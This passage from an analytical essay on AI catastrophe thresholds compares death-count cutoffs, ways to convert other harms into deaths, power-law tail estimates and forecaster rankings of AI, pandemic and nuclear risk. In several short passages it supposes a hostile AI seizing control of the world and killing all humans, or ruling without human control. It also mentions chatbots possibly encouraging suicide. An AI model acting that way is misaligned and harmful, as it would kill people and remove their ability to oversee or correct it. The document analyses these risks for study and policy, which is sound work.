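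Later work has mostly described the risks in more detail without settling how much risk to accept. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to mass deaths, but does not set a tolerable probability for that outcome. Companies that follow the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI define the levels of risk they will accept, mainly in terms of what their models can do, and choose the numbers themselves.

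In 2026, Saeri and colleagues came closer to pairing a level of harm with a tolerable probability. They wrote that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". That is about 1 in 50 a year, for a class of harm that starts at a million deaths. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 200 times stricter, even though it applies to accidents with a thousandth as many deaths. Some catastrophes in the survey cause only financial loss, but even allowing for those, a 10 percent chance is hard to reconcile with the standards of other industries. However, they use 10 percent only as a reference point for comparing risks, and they don't say what lower probability would be tolerable.

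### The same argument in ethics

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about when a catastrophe can override a moral rule. Deontologists believe that some acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would have the best results. But many people would find it absurd to forbid the torture if it were the only way to find a hidden nuclear device and save a million people. In 1989 the legal philosopher Michael Moore therefore declared himself a "threshold deontologist". On this view, the rule applies when two or three lives are at stake, but not when the number is high enough.

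Larry Alexander examined this position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). Moore's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) summarizes his basic worry as being that the threshold is ad hoc and arbitrary, something deontologists add only to escape awkward cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* raises the question of why the threshold for torture should be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000. It also describes an odd result that Alexander noticed. Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives, and 999 people are in danger. A rescuer may not kill one person to save them. But if she first puts one more person in danger, the number reaches 1,000, and she may then kill the innocent person to save the 1,000.

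Moore replies that whether the charge succeeds depends on a more basic question about deontology. One possible answer is that moral rules and human lives both carry weight. If so, the lives must outweigh the rule at some point, and "threshold" is just the name for that point. This defence doesn't apply to the 100-million criterion as a way of sorting disasters, because sorting them doesn't involve weighing one thing against another. It fits a legal trigger better, because stopping a frontier model has drawbacks, and at some level of danger the harm prevented becomes large enough to justify them.

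In the sliding-scale version of threshold deontology, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes far less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Legislators could apply the same principle by requiring a report when a model endangers 50 people and allowing a shutdown only for much greater dangers. Critics of threshold deontology say that a sliding scale ends up giving the same answers as a theory that weighs consequences. Opponents of catastrophe thresholds could similarly argue that if the line moves with the cost of each measure, the decision depends entirely on comparing costs and benefits, as in the benefit test of the FRONTIER Act.

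### Reasons to keep a line

Defenders of a threshold can reply that many useful categories have no exact border. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and there seems to be no exact second at which looking away becomes wrong. Schoenfield argues that if moral facts are independent of what people think, this vagueness belongs to morality itself and isn't due to loose language or ignorance. There might then be no precise threshold to find, and the objection that nobody can locate one would be much weaker.

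This reply works well for loose definitions but less well for the 100-million criterion, which is exact. Chin, for example, describes catastrophic risk as a danger of widespread harm "such as several million fatalities", and readers can follow his analysis without knowing whether 2 million deaths would qualify. To use this reply, defenders of the 100-million criterion would have to say that the number only stands for something vaguer, such as a disaster too large for the rest of the world to absorb.

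Philosophers who study moral status, or which beings matter morally for their own sake, face the same objection when they require a certain degree of some mental capacity. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* answers that crossing such a threshold brings a moderate change in moral status, not a radical one, and rejects the alternative answer that the thresholds are merely vague. Crossing a catastrophe threshold should also make only a moderate difference. The exact position of the line hardly matters if a disaster with 101 million deaths gets slightly more research money than one with 99 million, but it matters a great deal if the first gets all the money and the second gets none.

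A line can also be useful without marking any moral difference. Driving at 31 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 30, but a town needs one speed limit that drivers and police both know. Similarly, a shared threshold of 100 million deaths lets forecasters settle bets and researchers compare results. Agreeing on a number matters more than which number people choose, and a round one is easy to agree on. This is a strong argument for using a threshold in forecasts and reporting rules, but it doesn't show that anyone should rank risks by it.

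Replacing the number with a phrase would not remove arbitrariness from the law either. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which a law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time" and each defendant in a row of otherwise identical defendants has waited one day longer for trial than the last. One day can't make a delay unreasonable, but somewhere in the row a court has to try one defendant and release the next. Endicott adds that a precise rule can also be arbitrary, when it no longer serves the reason for the law. Lawmakers choosing between "mass casualties" and "more than 50" are therefore choosing between two kinds of arbitrariness.

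The most serious objection to doing without a line is that nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate expected deaths. Suppose the analyst's probability in the comparison above is ten times too high for risk A and ten times too low for risk B. The correct figures are then 99,000 expected deaths for A and just over a million for B, which reverses the ranking. Errors of that size are quite possible for AI. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and those outcomes account for much of the expected harm if harms follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

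A death threshold also requires judging probabilities, though it seems to require only a judgment about how many people a disaster would kill. With enough bad luck, almost any new technology could contribute to 100 million deaths, so people have to leave out the least likely scenarios to keep the category from including everything. Rhodes and Kemp did this with the word "plausibly", and California's legislators with "foreseeable and material". An explicit probability estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, but other people can at least see it and challenge it.

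## Can other harms be counted as deaths?

The 100-million criterion also covers an "equivalent harm", so someone has to decide how much of another harm is as bad as 100 million deaths. Financial loss is the easiest harm to start with, because several definitions already give a sum of money alongside a number of deaths.

### The price of a death

Dividing the financial loss by the number of casualties gives an implied price per casualty. The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA uses $1 billion and 50 deaths or serious injuries, which implies $20 million per casualty. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave $10 trillion and 10 million deaths as their example, or $1 million per death. MIT FutureTech started the top class in its expert survey at $100 billion or 1 million deaths, which implies $100,000 per death. The last column of the table shows the financial loss equal to 100 million deaths at each price.

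| Where the figures come from | Price per death or casualty | Loss equal to 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $20 million | $2,000 trillion |
| New York's original RAISE Act | $10 million | $1,000 trillion |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | $1 million | $100 trillion |
| MIT FutureTech, top class | $100,000 | $10 trillion |

None of these people offered their figures as an exchange rate. When California's legislators cut the number of casualties from 100 to 50, they left the $1 billion unchanged. That doubled the implied price per casualty, but there is no sign that they had come to value a life twice as highly. MIT FutureTech's figures imply different prices in different classes. Its fourth class starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death, ten times the price in the class above.

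California's test does not add deaths and property damage together. Suppose a cyberattack kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. Treating the test's two thresholds as equivalent would value each casualty at $20 million and put the total harm at $1.7 billion, yet the attack meets neither threshold. MIT FutureTech likewise told its experts to judge an event by its most severe harm, not by the total.

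The 200-fold spread between $100,000 and $20 million therefore arises because people chose the two numbers separately, for different purposes, and not because they disagree 200-fold about the value of a life. This means the results are not a sound basis for interpreting "equivalent harm". COVID-19 cost the world economy more than $12 trillion, by the International Monetary Fund's estimates. That loss alone would meet the 100-million criterion at MIT FutureTech's implied $100,000 per death, but would equal only about 600,000 deaths at California's $20 million.

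Governments do deliberately put a price on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. The figure has risen from $9.1 million in 2012, along with prices and incomes. At the same rate of growth, it would pass SB 53's $20 million in about 2035.

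At $14.2 million each, 100 million deaths would equal a loss of $1,420 trillion, or about 12 years of world economic output. Hardly any financial loss could count as an equivalent harm on that basis. But economists derive this value from small risks in an otherwise normally functioning country, and it depends on income. Adjusting for income would bring it closer to $2 million at the world average, and would put a higher price on an American's life than on an Indian's. A defender of the criterion could avoid the problem by counting the deaths caused by an economic collapse instead of the money lost.

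Leaving a harm without a price is also dangerous, because officials can easily give it too little weight when the other side of the comparison has a number. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long valued a statistical life at around $11.7 million, as Lubin reports in *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life*. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, according to AP's *EPA says it will stop calculating health care savings* (2026). It argued that the estimates gave a false impression of precision and said it would still consider people's health, but it kept calculating what the rules cost businesses.

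### Injuries and lost years of life

Researchers measure the burden of disease and injury in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a scale that doesn't depend on income. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to living with an illness or injury. *Disability weights in the global burden of disease 2010 study* (Voigt and King, 2014) explains that this lets researchers compare conditions with quite different symptoms.

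DALYs = (deaths × years each person would otherwise have lived) + (people injured × disability weight × years each lives with the injury)

The disability weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death, as in the World Health Organization's formula in *The Global Burden of Disease concept*.

In the earlier example, a nerve agent attack on a theatre kills 12 people and leaves 45 with lasting damage. If every victim had 40 years left to live, the deaths account for 12 × 40 = 480 DALYs. If the damage is as disabling as a severe brain injury, which has a weight of 0.637 in the global set of weights from 2013, the injuries add 45 × 0.637 × 40, or about 1,147. The total of 1,627 is equivalent to about 41 deaths, whereas California would count 57 casualties. If the damage is more like an ordinary long-term nerve injury, with a weight of 0.113, the attack is equivalent to about 17 deaths.

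By the same method, about 157 million severe brain injuries would equal 100 million deaths. However, DALYs also weight each death by the years of life lost. If 100 million people with 40 years left die, they lose 4 billion years of life, compared with 1 billion if they had 10 years left. The 100-million criterion treats both cases alike, so anyone who uses DALYs to convert injuries into deaths has to specify how old the 100 million are.

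The weights come from surveys. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries*, gave 37,318 people short descriptions of two patients at a time and asked which was healthier. Of the 226 conditions they could compare with the global set, 55 had weights that differed by more than a factor of two. The Japanese weight for losing a toe was 13 times the global one. If a severe brain injury is given its Japanese weight of 0.455, 220 million such injuries would equal 100 million deaths.

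Other surveys agreed more closely with the global study. In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, the results from four European countries fell within the global study's margin of error for 82 percent of conditions. But most people who answer such surveys have to imagine the injury. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* used the answers of hospital patients instead. The resulting weights were higher than the global ones for 22 kinds of injury, up to 22 times higher, but lower for severe brain injuries and spinal injuries at the neck.

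Nomura and colleagues also asked people to weigh deaths against disabilities, the comparison that an "equivalent harm" depends on most directly. Respondents chose which of two health programmes does more good: one that saves 1,000 people from immediate death, or one that saves between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong illness or disability. People ought to choose the second programme more often when the condition is more severe, and in the earlier global study they did. In Japan about half chose it however severe the condition was, so the researchers had to use the global study's answers to set their scale. The Japanese respondents may have been careless, since they were members of a paid online panel and about a fifth of them contradicted themselves when shown the same pair of patients twice. But many people may also have no settled view about how many cases of disability are as bad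 as one death.

DALYs are still good enough for a rough conversion. A disaster that left a billion people with severe brain injuries would be worse than 100 million deaths on any of these weights. But researchers designed the weights to measure loss of health, not a wider loss of well-being, so a healthy prisoner in a labour camp would score zero.

### Tyranny, lost control and suffering

MIT FutureTech put "authoritarian lock-in" and a total surveillance state in the same class as more than 1 million deaths. That sets a minimum for how bad they are, but doesn't establish whether a permanent dictatorship is as bad as 1 million deaths or 100 million.

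A defender of the 100-million criterion could extend the life-year method to dictatorship. Suppose life under a world dictatorship is 5 percent worse than life in freedom. With 8.3 billion people, the world would lose the equivalent of 415 million years of good life every year. In under ten years, the total would exceed the 4 billion years lost in 100 million deaths. If life were only 1 percent worse, it would take 48 years. A dictatorship that lasted for centuries would meet the criterion on almost any estimate of how much worse life would be, so the defender wouldn't need a precise estimate in that case.

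A critic can reject the assumption that political freedom belongs on the same scale as life and death. No survey supports the 5 percent, and supporters of the regime might say that their lives had improved. The defender could then appeal to the risks people would accept. In a population of 8.3 billion, 100 million deaths would mean a 1.2 percent chance of dying for each person. If nearly everyone would accept that risk to escape a lifetime of dictatorship, they must think the dictatorship is worse, and people who join uprisings often accept far higher risks. The critic can grant all this and reply that even a gamble everyone would accept beforehand ends with 100 million people who have lost everything, and that their loss may matter more than the smaller losses of the rest.

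#### Rule by a kind AI

The loss of human control is harder to convert into deaths, because if an AI ruled kindly, the life-year method might count its rule as a benefit. A defender could still equate the loss with deaths by valuing self-government for its own sake, but a critic who cares only about well-being will reject that premise.

The other way to count a loss of control is by expected deaths, since people without control can't protect themselves if the AI changes. A 5 percent chance that it later kills everyone amounts to 415 million expected deaths, and even a 1.2 percent chance amounts to about 100 million. But this treats a risk as a harm. By the same reasoning, a 2 percent chance of an asteroid killing everyone would be a catastrophe even if the asteroid missed. A critic can therefore say that losing control makes a catastrophe more likely but isn't itself one, and that it should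 be counted in an estimate of risk.

#### Suffering, in humans and in AI systems

For mass suffering, the defender's calculation may be simpler. Bostrom and Cirkovic write that on many theories of value some conditions are worse than death, such as permanent and extreme forms of slavery or mind control. They suggest adding a "hellish" level beyond "terminal" on their scale of intensity. If 40 years of torment are twice as bad as losing 40 years of life, then 50 million victims would equal 100 million deaths. DALYs can't express this, because their weights stop at 1.

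The critic replies that no condition is worse than death while the victim might still be rescued, or that human life has a value that suffering can't cancel. Some victims of terrible cruelty have also fought hard to stay alive. But the defender doesn't need to claim that torment is worse than death. If it is only half as bad, the torment of 200 million people, fewer than live in Brazil, would meet the 100-million-life criterion.

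Bostrom and Cirkovic measure the scope of a disaster by how many people "and other morally relevant beings" it affects. If some AI systems can suffer, they could be among those beings, and there could be a great many of them, because copying software is cheap. A defender might multiply the chance that they can suffer by the amount of suffering:

1 percent chance × 100 billion copies × 10 years × a weight of 0.4 = 4 billion years

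That again equals 100 million deaths among people with 40 years left. All four numbers are invented, and a critic can object to each. Many people think that software can't suffer. Even if it can, a thousand identical copies in the same state might count as one sufferer rather than a thousand. It's also unclear how long a year is for a system that works a hundred times faster than a person. The 1 percent raises the same problem as the asteroid, because the actual harm is either zero or a hundred times the calculated figure, depending on whether the copies can suffer.

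Anyone who accepts this kind of calculation for AI also has to consider farm animals, whose ability to suffer is much better established. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, many after short lives in cramped sheds. Even if a year of a chicken's suffering counts for far less than a year of human life, farming might meet the 100-million criterion every few years. Some defenders would accept this, but the criterion would then no longer pick out rare events.

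### Do small harms add up?

The calculations for dictatorship and mild injuries depend on adding up many small losses until they outweigh a death. This can give results that most people find absurd, such as that an hour-long tension headache for everyone on Earth would be as bad as almost 900 deaths. A tension headache has a weight of 0.037 in the global set, so the total would be about 35,000 DALYs.

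The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a similar example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician trapped in a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks the station should stop the broadcast however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the technician's. On this view, making billions of people's lives slightly worse can never be as bad as 100 million deaths.

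Alastair Norcross replied to this kind of argument in *Comparing Harms* (1997) by pointing out that most people accept current speed limits, although lower ones would save lives, because driving slowly would inconvenience everyone else. The headache example also looks different when stated as a risk to each person. If 900 of 8.3 billion people die, each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 9 million. That is roughly the risk of dying on a nine-mile drive in the United States, which plenty of people would make to buy a painkiller.

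On an intermediate view, lesser harms can add up to outweigh a death only if each one is serious enough to be comparable with dying. Severe brain injuries, slavery and torture would then count towards the 100-million criterion, but headaches would not. A dictatorship would count if it subjected people to prison camps and constant fear, but might not if it only took away their vote every few years. This is probably the best way to read "or an equivalent harm", because it includes the cases that existential risk researchers fear most without counting a very large number of inconveniences as a catastrophe. However, it requires a second threshold, for how bad each person's loss has to be, which will be no easier to justify than the 100-million threshold.

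### Harm spread over many separate cases

Some harms are serious for each victim but happen one at a time. General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, but the deaths happened in separate crashes over many years. A rule that requires more than 50 casualties in a single incident, as California's AI law does, would not have counted any of them.

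An AI model can cause harm in the same way, because millions of people use it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, and the chatbot may have persuaded some of them to get help. But the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

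If conversations with a chatbot led to the death of one in every 10,000 of those 1.2 million people, 120 people would die, more than twice California's threshold. SB 53 would not count these deaths as a catastrophe, because they would not result from a single incident. Removing the words "single incident" would not be enough to include them, because the law's list of conduct doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages suicide. California deals with this danger in a separate law, SB 243, which since January 2026 has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

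A casualty count does not capture some other harms. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", so it might have treated the thefts as one event. But even if every victim had lost several million dollars, the total would have been far below the bill's $1 billion threshold.

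Regulators already count deaths that nobody can trace to a particular event. AP reports that under President Biden the EPA expected its rule on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032. Nobody can identify these people, so researchers estimate the number by comparing death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air. They could similarly compare people who use chatbots with people who don't, but people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, which would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

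A single-incident rule makes sense for urgent reports, because a company can't report within 15 days of discovering an incident unless it can tell when one has happened. Adding up every death connected with a model would also penalize widely used models, since 51 deaths among 800 million users is about one per 16 million users. A better rule for slow harms would group cases that share a cause, as car regulators do when they order a recall, and count them over a fixed period. If the same fault in a model contributed to more than 50 deaths in a year, the company would have to report it, even if the deaths happened in separate incidents.

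Whether a harm meets the 100-million criterion can depend on the period over which deaths are counted. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, which adds up to 100 million in about 14 years but only about 35 million in five. An AI product that harmed its users one at a time would have to kill about three times as many people a year as tobacco does to meet the criterion within five years.

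## Does the choice of line change which AI risks come first?

A regulator who worries about events with more than 50 deaths and a researcher who worries about events with more than 100 million may still want to prevent the same events. That depends partly on whether most of the expected deaths come from small events or large ones. If most come from a few enormous disasters, anyone who wants to save as many lives as possible should start with those, whatever threshold they use. If most come from attacks like the one on the Tokyo subway, a researcher who looks only at events with more than 100 million deaths will miss those deaths.

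### Where the expected deaths fall

A simple model of a heavy-tailed distribution is the power law:

chance that an event kills more than x people = C × x^(−α)

C reflects how common such events are overall, and α determines how quickly they become rarer as the number of deaths rises. (This α is unrelated to the one in Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe.) If α is 1, events with ten times as many deaths are ten times as rare, which is the slope of the British F/N limit. If α is 0.5, they are about three times as rare, and if α is 1.5, they are about 32 times as rare.

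Suppose the formula holds from 50 deaths up to 8 billion. The chance of an event with almost exactly x deaths is then proportional to x^(−α−1), the rate at which the first curve falls. Multiplying by x deaths gives x^(−α), and adding this up over every size from a to b gives:

expected deaths from events between a and b ∝ (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α)) ÷ (1 − α)

If α is exactly 1, this would mean dividing by zero, and the sum is the natural logarithm of b ÷ a instead. The share of expected deaths from events above 100 million is the sum from 100 million to 8 billion, divided by the sum from 50 to 8 billion:

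- α = 0.5: (√8,000,000,000 − √100,000,000) ÷ (√8,000,000,000 − √50) = (89,443 − 10,000) ÷ (89,443 − 7) = 89 percent
- α = 1: ln(80) ÷ ln(160,000,000) = 4.38 ÷ 18.89 = 23 percent
- α = 1.5: (1/√100,000,000 − 1/√8,000,000,000) ÷ (1/√50 − 1/√8,000,000,000) = 0.0000888 ÷ 0.1414 = 0.06 percent

| α | Events above 50 deaths that also exceed 100 million | Share of expected deaths from events above 100 million |
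|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,400 | 89% |
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 23% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 2.8 billion | 0.06% |

If α is 0.5, events that kill more than 100 million people are very rare but account for most expected deaths. If α is 1.5, events that kill fewer than 5,000 people account for 90 percent of expected deaths, and the 100-million criterion excludes almost all of the expected toll.

Researchers have estimated α for wars and epidemics from historical death tolls. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) estimates α at about 0.5 for battle deaths in the larger wars between states since 1823. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found a value below 1 for epidemics. Recent pandemics can be used for a rough check. The forecasting group Samotsvety lists four in the last hundred years that killed more than 1 million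 people in a year, and adding the 1918 influenza, which falls just outside that period, brings the total to five. By the usual estimates, only the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million. If one pandemic in five is at least 50 times the minimum size, α is about 0.4, though five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

At values between 0.4 and 0.7, events that kill more than 100 million people account for roughly 73 to 93 percent of expected deaths. But almost no war or epidemic has been that large, so this share comes from extending the curve beyond the cases used to draw it. The true share could be much lower if something, such as governments closing borders, stops the largest events from growing.

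AI has no comparable record of past disasters. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a theoretical model instead. In this model, an AI system stays safe until some quantity, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, passes a threshold. Damage then grows as a power of how far the quantity exceeds the threshold. If the quantity itself sometimes takes very large values, damage follows a power law. This shows how AI losses could be heavy-tailed, but Perrier doesn't estimate α.

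#### When two AI risks change places

A single value of α for all AI risks would probably be misleading, since a nerve agent doesn't spread from person to person as a virus can. Suppose chemical attacks that use an AI model's advice kill more than 50 people once every 10 years, with an α of 1.5, and biological attacks do so once every 100 years, with an α of 0.5.

| Attacks that kill more than | Chemical | Biological |
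|---|---|---|
| 50 people | Once in 10 years | Once in 100 years |
| 500 people | Once in 320 years | Once in 320 years |
| 5,000 people | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 100 million people | Once in 28 billion years | Once in 140,000 years |

In this example, which uses invented figures, chemical attacks look like the greater danger at a threshold of 50 deaths, but biological attacks do at thresholds from 500 to 100 million. Biological attacks also account for about 6,300 expected deaths a year, compared with 15 for chemical attacks. The choice between 50 and 1,000 deaths can therefore matter more for priorities than the choice between 1,000 and 100 million.

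The power law also leaves out a possibility specific to AI, that a hostile AI could take control of the world and kill all 8 billion people, with few intermediate death tolls. That would add a separate lump of probability at the top of the scale, which no amount of data on smaller accidents could reveal.

### Forecasts at different thresholds

The evidence on how AI compares with other dangers comes mainly from people's judgment. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about both catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors). About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were specialists. They worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would answer.

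Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates of the chance that AI causes each outcome:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

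The participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts don't reflect current opinion. They are still useful because the same people judged several risks at both thresholds.

Samotsvety's October 2024 forecasts use a much lower threshold. Seven members of the group estimated the chance that each danger would kill more than 1 million people in a single year within the next ten years. The table ranks disease, AI and war or nuclear war at each of the three thresholds.

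| Threshold | Forecasters and period | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million deaths in a year | Samotsvety, ten years from 2024 | War, 23% | Natural pandemic, 22% | AI, 10% |
| More than a tenth of humanity in five years | Superforecasters, to 2100 | Nuclear war, 4% | AI, 2.13% | Disease, 1.8% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters, to 2100 | AI, 0.38% | Nuclear war, 0.074% | Disease, 0.012% |

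The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the forecasters, the period and the definition of war all differ. Samotsvety also let one event count several times, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. This kind of ranking would be pointless at a threshold of 50 deaths, because wars and disease kill more than 50 people every year.

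The second and third rows show a real change of order. When the line moves from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction, the superforecasters' estimate falls by a factor of 54 for nuclear war and 150 for disease, but by a factor of less than 6 for AI. Nuclear wars and epidemics tend to leave survivors on remote islands or in bunkers. Participants who thought AI might leave none argued that a hostile AI could keep inventing new ways to kill people. Others replied that it would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting down millions of people in remote places.

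#### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking is less certain than the decimal places make it look. Samotsvety's individual forecasts for AI ranged from 1 to 40 percent. The forecaster at 40 percent put the chance of superintelligence arriving within ten years at 40 percent, and the chance of a million deaths at 70 percent if it arrived and 20 percent if it did not. Another forecaster reported that their own estimate varied between 0.2 and 20 percent.

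Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion during the tournament hardly changed either side's views. The specialists may also have been unusual. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out. These figures come from readers' comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Another reader there cited the institute's separate survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates of extinction risk around a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody has shown how much less.

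The history of large disasters doesn't help much either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that it's unclear whether any recorded event meets the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests both killed people over decades.

The participants' funding choices did not always match their risk rankings. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, yet they gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 new researchers. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks, their answers after the tournament put nuclear war first and AI second. They probably favored AI for the extra resources because they thought it was short of money compared with nuclear security. Deciding where to spend additional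 money requires knowing what others already fund as well as how large each risk is.

A broader definition can also reduce disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe this century. When they were asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median of 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. The longer period may explain more of the smaller gap than the lower threshold does, but much of the dispute seems to be about how soon and how completely things could go wrong.

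#### Epidemics that AI helps to cause

In 2025 the institute studied one AI risk at a threshold of 100,000 deaths. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics caused by people, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

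The extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The true number depends on how many of these epidemics would be far larger than the minimum, which the forecast doesn't specify. The power law gives an idea of the range:

| α | Average deaths in an epidemic above 100,000 | Extra expected deaths a year | Chance that such an epidemic exceeds 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
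| 0.5 | 28 million | 340,000 | 1 in 32 |
| 1 | 1.1 million | 14,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 300,000 | 3,600 | 1 in 32,000 |

Another estimate is close to the middle row. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers attacks by lone individuals. It assumes that AI lets another 10 percent of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

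Both studies therefore support the same priority at any threshold of 100,000 deaths or more. If AI makes such epidemics five to seven times as likely, that increase is worth preventing whether the analyst cares about COVID-sized epidemics or only about ones that kill 100 million. The tail affects how much to spend, since the first and last rows differ almost a hundredfold.

### Do survivable catastrophes threaten the long-term future?

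Beckstead (2015) argues in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* that even people who care above all about the distant future should not neglect catastrophes short of extinction. People who accept Parfit's view of extinction might otherwise think these catastrophes deserve little attention. Beckstead wrote the paper to explain the priorities of the organization now called Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on global risks.

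His argument compares two products. A catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions is much more likely than extinction, and there is some chance that civilization would never fully recover from it. So for each kind of danger:

long-term threat from survivable catastrophes = chance of one × chance that civilization never fully recovers

long-term threat from extinction = chance of extinction

Beckstead guesses that recovery is much more likely than not, but that the two threats are still of roughly similar size for most dangers. The case rests on how little we know about why the last few centuries brought unprecedented scientific and social progress. Historians disagree about the cause. When Beckstead asked them, David Christian thought that something like industrialization was bound to happen eventually, while Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without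 which nobody would have developed antibiotics or computers. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed today's scientific institutions might end that progress for good. No catastrophe since the progress began has killed much more than 5 percent of humanity, so we don't know how well it would survive a larger one.

He also describes how the damage might last. A disaster might hit the few regions that produce most new science, and progress might stall for decades. During that time another catastrophe could strike, an authoritarian state could become dominant, or people could use up the fuels they would need to industrialize again. A violent and less open world might also develop powerful AI more carelessly.

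The tournament's medians can be used to test how much his conclusion depends on the chance of recovery. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' medians are 4 percent for catastrophe and 0.074 percent for extinction, which leaves 3.926 percent for catastrophes short of extinction. Extinction and survivable catastrophes threaten the long-term future equally if the chance of never recovering from a survivable one is 0.074 ÷ 3.926, or about 1.9 percent. If the chance is higher, survivable nuclear wars are the greater threat.

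| Danger, to 2100 | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of extinction | Chance of non-recovery that makes the threats equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease (superforecasters) | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear war (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 33% |

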